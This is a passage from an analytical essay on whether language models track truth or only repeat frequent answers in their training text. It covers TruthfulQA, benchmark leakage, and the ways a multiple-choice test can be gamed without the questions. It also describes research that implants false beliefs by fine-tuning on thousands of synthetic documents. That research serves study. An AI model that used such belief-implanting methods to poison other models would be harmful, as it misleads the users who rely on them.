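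GPT-J's tendency to choose words that often appear with the subject explains only some of its failures. In 38% of them, the model chose a word that appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. A model that always chose the word found with the subject in the most documents would do this in every failure. On average, GPT-J's wrong answers appeared in 35% of the documents that mentioned the subject, while the right answers appeared in 46%.

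The proportion was much higher for rare facts, reaching 95% where the right answer hardly ever appeared with the subject. Part of this increase is inevitable, because almost any associated word is more common than an answer with a count near zero. But GPT-J's wrong answers were not random, since the words it gave for these rarest facts appeared in 26% of the subject's documents on average, compared with 1% for the right answers.

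Kang and Choi found that fine-tuning on similar questions made the models more accurate, but that the models still did worse on facts that were rare in the original training text, even when those facts were in the fine-tuning examples. Zhang, Li and Wu offer a possible explanation in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*: models fine-tuned on a limited amount of text tend to learn which words occur together instead of the fact that connects them.

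Elazar and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of these associations in BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. They compared the word that co-occurred most often with a subject to the word that ranked second, adjusting for how often each co-occurred with it. They also changed the relation between the subject and the missing word. For example, "Apple" is a good completion of "Safari is a product of __", but a model that also completes "Safari was sold to __" with "Apple" may not be using most of the sentence.

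On this scale, a system that always gives the most associated word scores 100, and one that always gives the correct answer scores 0.23. The basic version of BERT scored 18.5, and 25 versions trained from different random starting points averaged 17.8. Another model, RoBERTa, scored only 5.8, but it tended more strongly to give whatever word usually completes that kind of sentence, regardless of the subject.

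The effect differed greatly between types of fact. Across the 25 versions of BERT, it was close to zero for people's occupations but about 58 for manufacturers and for capitals, so a single average can mislead readers about how far a model relies on associations. These figures are estimates from existing models, not results of retraining them, and they depend on Elazar and colleagues having accounted for everything that affects both the counts and the answers. Some of the effect may come from guesses, since Safari may never have been sold to anyone, or the text may not contain the buyer's name.

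A controlled experiment shows that this kind of error can arise without any false statements in the training text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models on artificial text containing pairs of similar statements, one common and one rare. To illustrate the design, they use "Happy New Year" as the common phrase and "Happy Groundhog Day" as the rare one. The error is to complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". They measured how often models made this kind of error relative to how often they completed the common phrase correctly, and found that this relative error rate R followed

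R = α · log(P/P₀),

where P is the number of common statements for each rare one, and α and P₀ are constants. Because the relationship is logarithmic, going from 2 common statements per rare one to 4 adds as much to the error rate as going from 50 to 100.

Each prompt here had only one ending in the training text, whereas in Krestnikov's texts right and wrong answers competed directly. A model that reproduced how often each ending followed a given prompt would therefore always complete the rare phrase correctly, however often the common one appeared. The errors must come from how networks generalise between similar prompts. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* also reports that larger models made relatively more of these errors, whereas Pan and colleagues found that larger models did better on real facts. The effect may therefore be real without determining how accurate a large model is overall.

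### Popular wrong answers in ChatGPT

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked for the same kind of competition in a model that people used, an early version of ChatGPT. They asked it who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. Roughly 40% to 70% of its wrong answers were more popular than the right answer, measured by how many language editions of Wikipedia covered them. Between 20% and 40% of its wrong answers appeared with the subject of the question in more Wikipedia articles than the right answer did.

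The first of these figures is less striking than it looks, because even if wrong answers were as popular as right ones on average, the wrong answer would be the more popular of the two about half the time. For films, the median wrong director appeared in 5 language editions, compared with 21 for the right one. Birthplaces do fit the popularity explanation. The median was 186 editions for the wrong city and 75 for the right one, and ChatGPT gave the same few cities repeatedly. But a sensible guesser would also do this when asked about an unfamiliar player.

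The figure for articles in common is better evidence, because a randomly chosen director would seldom appear with a film more often than its actual director does. But at least 60% of the wrong answers didn't appear with the subject more often than the right answer did. Ni and colleagues had to use Wikipedia as a stand-in for ChatGPT's training text, so some of these wrong answers may have been more strongly associated with the subject in other training text.

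The newer models that Pan and colleagues tested don't seem to depend much on the subject's name. Eight leading models gave both accepted answers almost as often when a question described its subject (Mother Teresa, for example) as when it gave the name. The average difference was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A model that only linked names with dates should have done worse on the descriptions, unless it first worked out the name and then used the same link.

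### How much of the variation frequency explains

Graphs of accuracy against frequency can make the relationship look closer than it is, because each point averages over many questions. As a rough illustration, suppose that half of a test's questions have about ten matching documents and half have about 10,000, and that BLOOM gets 25% of the first group right and 55% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 40%, and each group differs from this by 15 points. The share of the variation in right and wrong answers that the grouping explains is

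0.15² / (0.40 × 0.60) ≈ 9%.

So a thousandfold difference in frequency would leave about 91% of the variation unexplained. The true unexplained share could be lower, because errors in counting documents weaken the measured relationship. Kandpal and colleagues report an R² (the proportion of variation explained) of 0.98, but that measures how closely BLOOM's average accuracy on rare facts follows model size.

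Model size affects accuracy even when frequency stays the same. On questions with more than 100,000 matching documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. Both were trained on the same text, so the difference can't come from how often the answers appear in the text.

Variation that frequency doesn't explain might come from ambiguous questions, the wording of the prompt, or which passages the model happened to retain, so it isn't automatically evidence of truth-tracking. A better measure would be how often a model gives the right answer when the training text favours a wrong one. Kang and Choi's figure of 38% covers only the failures, so it doesn't show how often GPT-J named the right owner or birthplace when another word had the higher count.

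## What do models say when training text favours a falsehood?

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was designed to test what models say when training text favours a falsehood. It has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and politics. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The correct answer is that the glass breaks, but a popular answer is seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability in the model's training text.

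The best model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones in the same family. Asked about the mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Frequency-matching would produce this trend, because a larger model learns the proportions in its text more accurately, and greedy decoding, which Lin and colleagues used, then tends to produce the most common answer.

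The 58% makes GPT-3 look better than it was, because replies such as "No comment" count as truthful. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. The other 37 percentage points came from answers that avoided a falsehood but told the reader nothing useful. The person gave true and informative answers 87% of the time, but could search the internet, which GPT-3 could not.

### How GPT-3's mistakes shaped the test

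Lin and colleagues wrote questions about misconceptions, tested them on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 questions, which they didn't test on the model.

Removing questions that GPT-3 answered correctly lowers its score, whatever caused its errors. Suppose a model repeats the popular falsehood on 300 of 1,000 questions and answers the other 700 correctly. If the researchers drop those 700, the model scores zero on the rest. GPT-3's score therefore doesn't measure how often it repeated misconceptions in general. The procedure could also make the largest GPT-3 look worse than the smaller versions, because it removed questions that the largest one got right but kept questions that only the smaller ones got right.

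Lin and colleagues tested other explanations for the trend. In the GPT-Neo/J family, which they had not used to choose the questions, larger models were also less truthful. The largest was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth its size. Rewording the questions made little difference. When the researchers changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, larger models did better than smaller ones. So the form of the questions probably doesn't explain most of the errors.

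We can be less sure that the falsehoods were more common than the truth in the training text, because Lin and colleagues chose questions based on people's misconceptions and GPT-3's answers, not by counting passages. A myth may be well known partly because so many people debunk it. This uncertainty also makes it hard to interpret GPT-3's score of 21% true and informative answers. If the falsehood was more common on every question, a model that always gave the most common answer in its training text would hardly ever give a true and informative one. Either GPT-3 sometimes gave a less common answer, or the truth was the most common answer to some questions.

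### Higher scores on an easier test

Larger models no longer do worse. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 follow-up that found a U-shaped curve, in which truthfulness fell as models grew and then rose again. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that by January 2025 the highest-scoring models were often the most capable overall, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

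High scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA are hard to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. That figure is chance accuracy for a guesser who uses the same patterns in the answers, so a model that scores 80% might be neither tracking truth nor repeating what is most frequent in its training text. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a system for testing model safety, nevertheless treats the percentage of correct choices as a direct measure of how well a model resists misconceptions.

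*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a response from the benchmark's creators, presents a version with only two answers to each question and recommends it because a model that sees more options might simply pick the odd one out. Nearly all models scored higher with two options, which the paper takes to suggest that the extra options gave them no clear advantage. This is weak evidence, since blind guessing is also right more often with two options than with more.

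Even with two options, the wording of the answers sometimes reveals which is true. The classifier in *Judging by the Cover* (2026) could distinguish true answers from false ones without the question, using only six features of an answer's text, such as whether it begins with a negation, how many words it has and how much it hedges. Joshi and colleagues also note that many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, so "no" is often the right answer. A model could do well by learning to contradict the question.

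### What might have raised the scores?

TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021, and *HalluLens* (2025) notes that developers often report scores on the test in their technical papers. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the test has leaked into training data. A model that improved because of such leaks has matched a new source, the answer key, and would have matched a false key just as readily. It would now answer the question about the mirror correctly but do no better on a myth that nobody had put in a test.

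Post-training on human judgments is another possible cause. If the raters check claims before rewarding them, the model's tracking of truth comes from those checks, but raters who believe the myth will reward it. Raters who reward caution can also raise a model's score by teaching it to decline to answer. The prompt raised GPT-3's score in this way, making the model more truthful without significantly changing the proportion of answers that were both true and informative.

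Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before the training and 74% afterwards. Human judges were stricter, but their figure also rose, from 32% to 58%. The test questions had no factual connection to the training questions, so the model could not have learned the test answers from the training examples. Fine-tuning on 20% of the TruthfulQA questions worked about as well as using 80%, but fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions didn't help.

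The improvement might still be partly a habit of contradicting TruthfulQA's questions. On 83 misconception questions from another test, the same training raised Alpaca's score only from 54% to 59%, and both figures have a margin of error of more than 10 points. Training on false answers had a clearer effect on the second test, lowering the score to 31%. This suggests that fine-tuning can affect truthfulness in general, but the rise from 39% to 74% probably overstates how much it improves answers about popular myths outside TruthfulQA.

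Reasoning before answering could help a model reject a myth without any new information about it. Suppose its training text often repeats that lightning never strikes the same place twice, but also describes a tower that lightning hits many times a year. If the model writes out the fact about the tower before answering, it could reject the saying. This would fit Roush's requirement that beliefs respond to the relations between propositions, and the model would be tracking truth through what it learned about the tower in training. But the model might instead reproduce an article that debunks the saying, and would then be relying on that article.

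Greater model size doesn't clearly favour either hypothesis. A larger model learns more precisely how common a myth is, but it also retains more of the rare passages that correct the myth and can learn finer distinctions between the people who repeat it and those who correct it. Developers have changed model size, training text and post-training together, so we can't tell from the rise in scores over the years how much each contributed.

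### Puzzles with a famous wrong answer

Researchers can also make a popular answer wrong by altering a familiar puzzle. In one, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one other item. The wolf will eat the goat, and the goat will eat the cabbage, if the farmer leaves them alone together. The shortest solution takes seven crossings. If the farmer has only a goat, one crossing is enough, but a model that continues the story in the usual way will still send the farmer back and forth. In the bat-and-ball problems from Wen and colleagues, changing the prices likewise makes the famous answer wrong.

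The type of error matters as much as the score. Suppose a model solves 95% of the original puzzles and 70% of the altered ones. If most of the additional errors are the famous answers to the originals, the model is probably reproducing familiar text instead of the right answer, much as GPT-4 erred towards probable sentences when it decoded ciphers. If the errors are scattered, the altered puzzles may just be harder. A fair test must also include the originals, because a model that has learned to expect a trick might give a new answer to an unaltered puzzle.

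A model that solves both the original and altered versions of a puzzle gives answers that depend on the facts in the puzzle. Researchers can change those facts, whereas they can't change whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck. But solving puzzles doesn't require the model to judge which of two conflicting claims about the world is true, so a model might do well on altered puzzles and still repeat myths.

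### How a model could weight its sources

Fine-tuning on a few true answers could improve answers on unrelated topics if the model had already learned which kinds of writer tend to be right. Joshi and colleagues propose that models group writers with similar habits into "personas", one of which is more truthful than the rest. The model infers from the question which persona is likely to be answering, and continues the text accordingly. In symbols,

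P(answer | question) = Σ P(persona | question) · P(answer | persona, question),

where the sum runs over the personas.

As an invented example, suppose that careful writers give the true answer about the mirror 95% of the time and casual writers 10% of the time, and that everyone else in each group repeats the superstition. If the model gives the careful persona a probability of p, the true answer has a probability of

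0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.85p.

At p = 0.2, the true answer has a probability of 27%, so the greedy answer is "bad luck". If fine-tuning raises p to 0.8, the true answer's probability rises to 78%. The greedy answer becomes the true one once p exceeds about 0.47, although the model has learned nothing new about mirrors. In support of this account, Joshi and colleagues used Alpaca's activations from before it began to answer to predict whether the answer would be truthful, and did somewhat better than chance.

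They also trained small models on arithmetic from seven invented writers. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, for example addition and subtraction. Four of the writers never used one of the operators in the training text. When two of the other three writers were usually right about every operator, the model gave the true meaning of the missing operator for a writer who had been right about the others, and the false meaning for one who had been wrong. When the other three writers were each right about different operators, the model gave the false meaning even for the most truthful writer.

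However, Joshi and colleagues decided at random which meaning of each operator to call true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave the training text unchanged, so the model would learn the same thing. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn which writers agree with each other and extend that agreement to a new topic. Writers who shared false beliefs would form a persona too. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features mark the truthful persona in real models, or whether those features are related to truth.

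Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models learn more from sources that were reliable before. They gave famous people made-up names and added statements about who each name stood for, such as that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, and only statements with one of the strings matched the answers to questions about the same names elsewhere in the text. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, without any questions or answers, so only the strings indicated which statements to trust.

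The effect was small but grew with model size, starting at about 1 billion parameters. In one test, however, the model learned more from statements with a new string than from those with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this result. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable string more than to favour the reliable one.

Ordinary writing has no such strings, but it varies in style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of biographies for them. For example, a newspaper-style text might give one date of birth and a novel-style text another. They trained LLaMA2-7B on equal numbers of biographies from each set, then counted how often it gave more probability to one version than the other.

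| Styles in conflict | How often the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

A model that only counted statements would score about 50% in every row. Larger models preferred newspapers over social media more strongly, and the preference reached 77.3% in Pythia-6.9B. None of these people exist, so neither version was true, and the experiment measured only a preference for certain kinds of text.

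Li and colleagues attribute the preference to agreement with other text. They tested this by adding biographies in a neutral style that backed one version or the other. When the extra texts supported newspapers and novels equally, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When they supported the novels nine times out of ten, the model preferred novels, including for people the extra texts didn't mention. So the weight the model gives a source seems to depend on how often that source agrees with the majority.

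This resembles frequency-matching, but it can produce true answers that a simple count can't. Suppose that scientific reports agree with most other text about thousands of ordinary facts, such as the boiling point of water, and contradict it only about a few popular myths. A model that gives the reports more weight because of that agreement could then follow them on the myths as well. Its answers about the myths would track the truth because people had checked the claims in the reports. The same process would also make the model more likely to repeat falsehoods from a propagandist who was accurate about everything except one subject.

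The weights would also have to be large enough to overcome repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert put two conflicting tables about an invented person or thing in the prompt and attributed each to a source. Models generally favoured governments over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users, but repetition could reverse these preferences. Fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. These tests involved conflicts within a prompt, so they don't show how many social media posts it takes to outweigh a newspaper article in training.

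### Training a model on a falsehood

Researchers can test what happens when a falsehood dominates new training text by creating that text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with synthetic document fine-tuning. One language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and the researchers then fine-tune another model on them. In the main experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each falsehood, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One falsehood was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

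They tried 24 falsehoods of varying plausibility. Some were about events after the model's original training text ended, such as the claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group. Others contradicted reports of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson's move to the LIV tour. Some were technical claims that sound plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and others were obviously false, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

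Models repeated most of the falsehoods when asked about them directly, and also used them in other tasks. The model trained on the cake documents used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and when it estimated bakeries' maintenance spending. It usually repeated such claims even when Slocum and colleagues told it that its recent training contained something false and asked it to answer from first principles. It also maintained them in four-turn debates against another model that pointed out contradictions. The model dropped a false claim much more readily if it appeared only in the prompt.

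Models' answers reflected the obvious falsehoods less consistently. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. The training documents changed some of the model's answers but did not remove what it had already learned about gravity.

Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were typically enough to make a model adopt a falsehood, though adding more helped when the falsehood was obvious. Training on paraphrases of a single description changed answers to direct questions about as much as training on varied documents did, but it had much less effect on answers about the falsehood's consequences. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none made almost no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, which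 fits the preference for formal text, although this change also made the documents more generic.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six falsehoods in Qwen3-32B and tried four ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, but none consistently reduced how often it gave the false answer. In one case, the model wrote that people commonly recommend 350°F for cakes but still gave the false answer, 450°F. Larger models adopted the falsehoods at least as much as smaller ones, across several families with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. These results make it less likely that reasoning or size alone will correct a falsehood that many consistent documents support. Popular myths may be easier to correct, however, because the training text usually also contains rebuttals.

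The pattern of resistance has two possible explanations. An obvious falsehood such as the cubic law of gravity conflicts with much else in the training text, including the orbits of planets, so a model that tracks truth through text should reject it. But the correct law also appears in far more documents than a golfer's career decision does, so a model that only matches frequencies would need more new documents before its answer changed. Both explanations predict what Slocum and colleagues found: the probability a model gave a falsehood beforehand predicted fairly well how strongly it would adopt the falsehood, explaining nearly 60% of the variation on most tests.

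To decide between them, researchers would need falsehoods that contradict equally many direct statements but differ in how much they conflict with the rest of the training text. Krestnikov's results suggest that such conflicts matter. His small models mostly showed no preference between a true rule and a consistent false one until other problems exposed the conflict. The same comparison in a large model would be more convincing than another list of falsehoods that it accepts or rejects.

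Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept many claims. Each training document followed a tag containing the claim that the document supported, and the researchers later put new false claims in the tag. They measured how often Qwen3-8B acted on a claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. When users challenged the model, it abandoned the false claim more easily than models trained on documents about one falsehood.

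However, training on documents about one falsehood also weakened the model's ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones, while training with the tag mostly preserved it. This fits the idea that documents can change how a model treats whole kinds of text as well as individual claims, but fine-tuning on such a narrow subject might have damaged the ability in some other way.

### Changing the text or changing the world

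Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 documents that gave 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes, and the model then answered 450°F, although bakers still use 350°F. In the chain from fact to text to answer, they changed the text but not the fact. The model's answer followed the text, so the model had no live access to the temperature bakers use. This is compatible with inherited tracking, because if bakers did use 450°F, cookbooks and articles would give that temperature, and a model that followed them would be right. A person who knew about baking only from those 40,000 documents would give the same answer as the model.

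Nozick's sensitivity condition concerns a change in the fact instead, and what follows depends on whether the text changes with it.

| What changes | Matches frequency | Inherits tracking | Tracks live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text changes, fact stays the same | Gives the falsehood once it is the most common answer | Gives the falsehood if it comes through sources that the model has learned to follow | Stays right |
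| Fact changes, text stays the same | Gives the old answer | Gives the old answer | Gives the new answer |
| Fact changes, and careful writers report it before most others do | Gives the old answer | Gives the new answer | Gives the new answer |

Sutradhar and Roger's model was trained to act on a claim it is given when it answers, whether or not the claim is true. It therefore tracks the fact only if someone updates the claim whenever the fact changes.

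Ordinary changes in the world could provide a better test of inherited tracking than myths or implanted falsehoods. Suppose that 9,000 passages name a company's former chief executive and 300 name the successor, who took over shortly before the training text ends. Nearly all the passages were true when written, but the most common answer is now false. A frequency-matcher names the former executive, while a model that takes account of dates can name the successor. Such questions may be hard for models. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which tests truthfulness in several languages, found that models handle universal knowledge better than questions whose answers depend on context and time. A wrong answer is evidence for either hypothesis only if the training text had already reported the change, because only a model with live access could have answered correctly about a later one.

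## Can models be right where no training text gave the answer?

If nobody has written down the answer to a question, a model can't get it right by picking the most common answer in its training text. It might instead have worked the answer out from other facts, calculated it, looked it up or guessed it. Researchers can make guessing very unlikely to succeed by asking for something like a long decimal number. To test a model properly on a popular myth, they have to count the training passages that support each side. With an unwritten answer, the main difficulty is making sure that no training passage gives it.

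### Facts that the training text only implies

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, made sure that no training text gave the answer by withholding the facts they later asked about. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about five places with names such as "City 50337", each giving the distance or direction to a known city. City 50337 was Paris, but no statement said so; one gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. Distances to three known cities are usually enough to locate a place, so a reader with a globe could have worked out the answer. When the researchers asked which city a name stood for, the models gave the right one 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning.

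The statements left out known cities within 2,000 km of the hidden place, because those would have given it away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't exactly match figures from earlier training. They also checked how often a model gave the same answer when asked about one of the other hidden places. The models gave the correct answer more often for the right place, which a model that always answered "Paris" would not have done. Even if the models only associated those distances with Paris, they had to find the one city that roughly fits all of them, which is the inference in question.

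In another task, models were trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and then wrote its definition, even for unusual functions such as x + 883. In a third task, they were trained on the results of single coin tosses. It takes at least 122 tosses to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, so a few examples can't reveal the answer. The models weren't very accurate when asked for the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "0.8" more probability than those trained on the 70% coin. The researchers could use this difference alone to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

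These experiments come closer to testing sensitivity than a quiz does, because the researchers decide what the facts are. If a name stands for Lagos instead of Paris, the distances change and the answers tend to change with them. The models still depend on the text, so their tracking is only inherited from it. A consistent set of false distances would have led them to the wrong city.

The ability was also unreliable. Treutlein and colleagues designed the tasks to elicit it and supplied about 5,000 statements for each hidden place, far more than ordinary text is likely to contain about an obscure fact. GPT-3.5 did worse when up to 200 of the statements were given in its prompt rather than in training, again without written reasoning. The models therefore probably inferred the hidden facts during training rather than by recalling the statements when they answered.

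Later work found that models draw broader conclusions from their training, some of them false. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises experiments by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code could correctly state that its code is insecure. But training a model to give nineteenth-century bird names made it act in general as though it were in the nineteenth century. A nineteenth-century writer would be a good explanation for a text full of old bird names, but the model's user is not living in that century.

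*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies this kind of inference, from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. It offers the same account of why models learn more from sources that were reliable before. A source's reliability would explain why its statements fit the rest of the text. Such inferences lead to the truth only when the truth is what explains the text.

### Unpublished problems in physics

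*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the old answer gave no clue to the new one. One problem moves a black hole calculation from five spacetime dimensions to four, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. The researchers asked for numerical answers that were hard to guess. Even someone with a 1% chance of guessing each answer would average only half a correct answer across the 50 problems.

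They tested five agents, meaning models connected to tools. All could write and run programs, and in one condition they could also search the web.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each agent attempted the problems only once in each condition, so the small differences between the columns could be due to chance. Search helped strikingly little, even though many of the problems need formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the literature. How often a formula appears in training text may well affect whether a model recalls it, but the models then had to use the formulas in calculations whose results were unpublished.

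Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the official solutions, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra. A model that had copied a leaked solution would have repeated the error. The researchers would have been less likely to notice an error that Astra shared with the official solution, but two separate calculations rarely produce the same long, wrong number unless both rely on the same faulty formula.

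Other problems may still have leaked, because some contributors used AI tools to help solve them. The problems are also routine by research standards. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist applies known techniques to extend a known result. So the test shows that the best agents can find correct answers that nobody had published, but not that they can devise new methods.

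A frequency-matcher should do better at deriving published results than at working out what follows when the assumptions change. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) tested five models on 63 physics problems with published results and 43 with changed assumptions. Scores ranged from 49% to 68% on the published results and from 19% to 74% on the changed problems, where the models worked without tools. The lowest scorer on the changed problems did at least 30 points better on the published results, as a frequency-matcher would, but the highest scorer did worse on the published results. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that changing the assumptions made no difference to the highest scorer, but there is no sign that it needed a published derivation to copy.

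### Proofs that nobody had written

We can be even surer that the training text didn't contain the answer to an open problem in mathematics, since specialists have searched for it for decades. Chandra and colleagues list several such problems that AI agents have solved. One is the Navier–Stokes problem of whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that it can, along with a version that a computer can check.

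Another is the "dying percolation" conjecture. Take an infinite grid and keep each link between neighbouring points with probability p. When p is low, the remaining links form only finite clusters, but above a critical value, p_c, there is also an infinite one. If θ(p) is the probability that a given point belongs to an infinite cluster, the conjecture is that

θ(p_c) = 0

in every dimension from two upwards. Mathematicians had already proved this in two dimensions and in high dimensions, but not in three. The new proof covers all of them, and it too exists in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step of a proof against fixed rules.

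A model that only repeated common opinion could have said that the percolation conjecture was true, because mathematicians expected it to be, but it could not have copied the proof. The unit distance conjecture is a better test of whether a model can judge a conjecture correctly without repeating common opinion. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. Text about the problem is more likely to have repeated his conjecture than to have denied it, but an AI system disproved it in 2026.

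When a system produces such proofs, the model's choices must be far better than random, even if the system makes many attempts and keeps only those the checker accepts. Suppose a proof requires 100 choices, each with five plausible options, and only one sequence of choices works. The probability of finding it at random is 5⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁰, so even trillions of attempts would almost certainly fail. Real theorems have many proofs, so the true probability is higher, but a checker can only accept a valid proof if the model writes one.

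Although a theorem couldn't have been false, an attempted proof of it can be invalid. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof even if many textbooks contain something similar, so a model working with a checker can find out whether its proof is valid. But the model's successes alone don't show how often it would claim to have a proof when it didn't.

Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that proofs by language models can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. They point out that reliability isn't enough even without AI. For example, some tests can show a number to be prime with any desired probability short of certainty, but mathematicians don't count the result as a proof. They also argue that we can't be confident that a model has learned the same concepts as human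 mathematicians, so it might diverge from them in a new case. They deny that having humans or computers check the proofs would supply the missing justification.

This objection matters for what mathematicians can learn from a proof, but much less for whether the theorem is true, because Lean checks the proof by the same rules whatever concepts the model has. Mathematicians still need to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can do this by reading it, and it is usually far shorter than the proof.

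### Events after the training text ends

No training text can report the outcome of an event that hasn't happened. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares professional forecasters with AI bots on questions about future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

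Individual bots have sometimes done better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first, fourth and fifth place in another Metaculus contest on 20 August. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, though the leaderboard is public. In Wilson's individual ranking, however, professionals took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12.08 points, so the near tie describes only the best systems.

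A forecast can track an event even though it comes before the event and so can't depend on it the way a report does. A falling barometer, for example, can track an approaching storm because low air pressure affects both the reading and the weather. Roush's conditional probabilities allow for this kind of tracking. Over many questions, we can check how often a forecaster gives a high probability to events that happen and how often to events that don't.

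A forecaster can also do fairly well from general frequencies. Suppose a central bank changes its interest rate in two months out of twelve. Someone who knew only this would put the chance of a change at 17% every month. A forecaster who tracks the bank's decisions would give a higher probability before the two months with a change than before the other ten. Professionals use general frequencies too, so a tie with them doesn't show how much either group learned from current evidence. But bots could probably have used these frequencies in 2025, when they were 20 points behind, so frequencies alone don't explain the improvement well.

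Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains that an AI forecasting system is usually an ordinary leading model with a program that guides it through a long research process. The system can therefore look up recent events. It can also find other people's forecasts, and a bot that copied the current price on a prediction market would only be repeating a popular opinion. But copying the price can't earn much money on that market. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on one market in seven months. Alexander believes him, but people who lost money would have had less reason to mention it, so this is much weaker evidence than the Metaculus scores.

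### Common steps and uncommon answers

A critic can accept all these results and still argue that a model solves a new problem by recombining pieces of reasoning that are common in its training text, even though the answer itself isn't there.

The best direct evidence for this comes from Ruis and colleagues, who studied two models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much less probable a model's solution would become if a document were deleted from its training data and the model retrained. Retraining the model for each of millions of documents is impossible, so they used a mathematical approximation to estimate the effect of each of 5 million documents from the models' pretraining. They then looked for the answer to each question among the 500 most influential documents.

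For factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, the most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical problems, the figures were 7% and zero. The steps of many arithmetic solutions appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but in documents that had little influence. Problems that required the same method with different numbers tended to have the same influential documents. For each of the 20 problems about the slope of a line, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included a formula or a program for calculating slopes.

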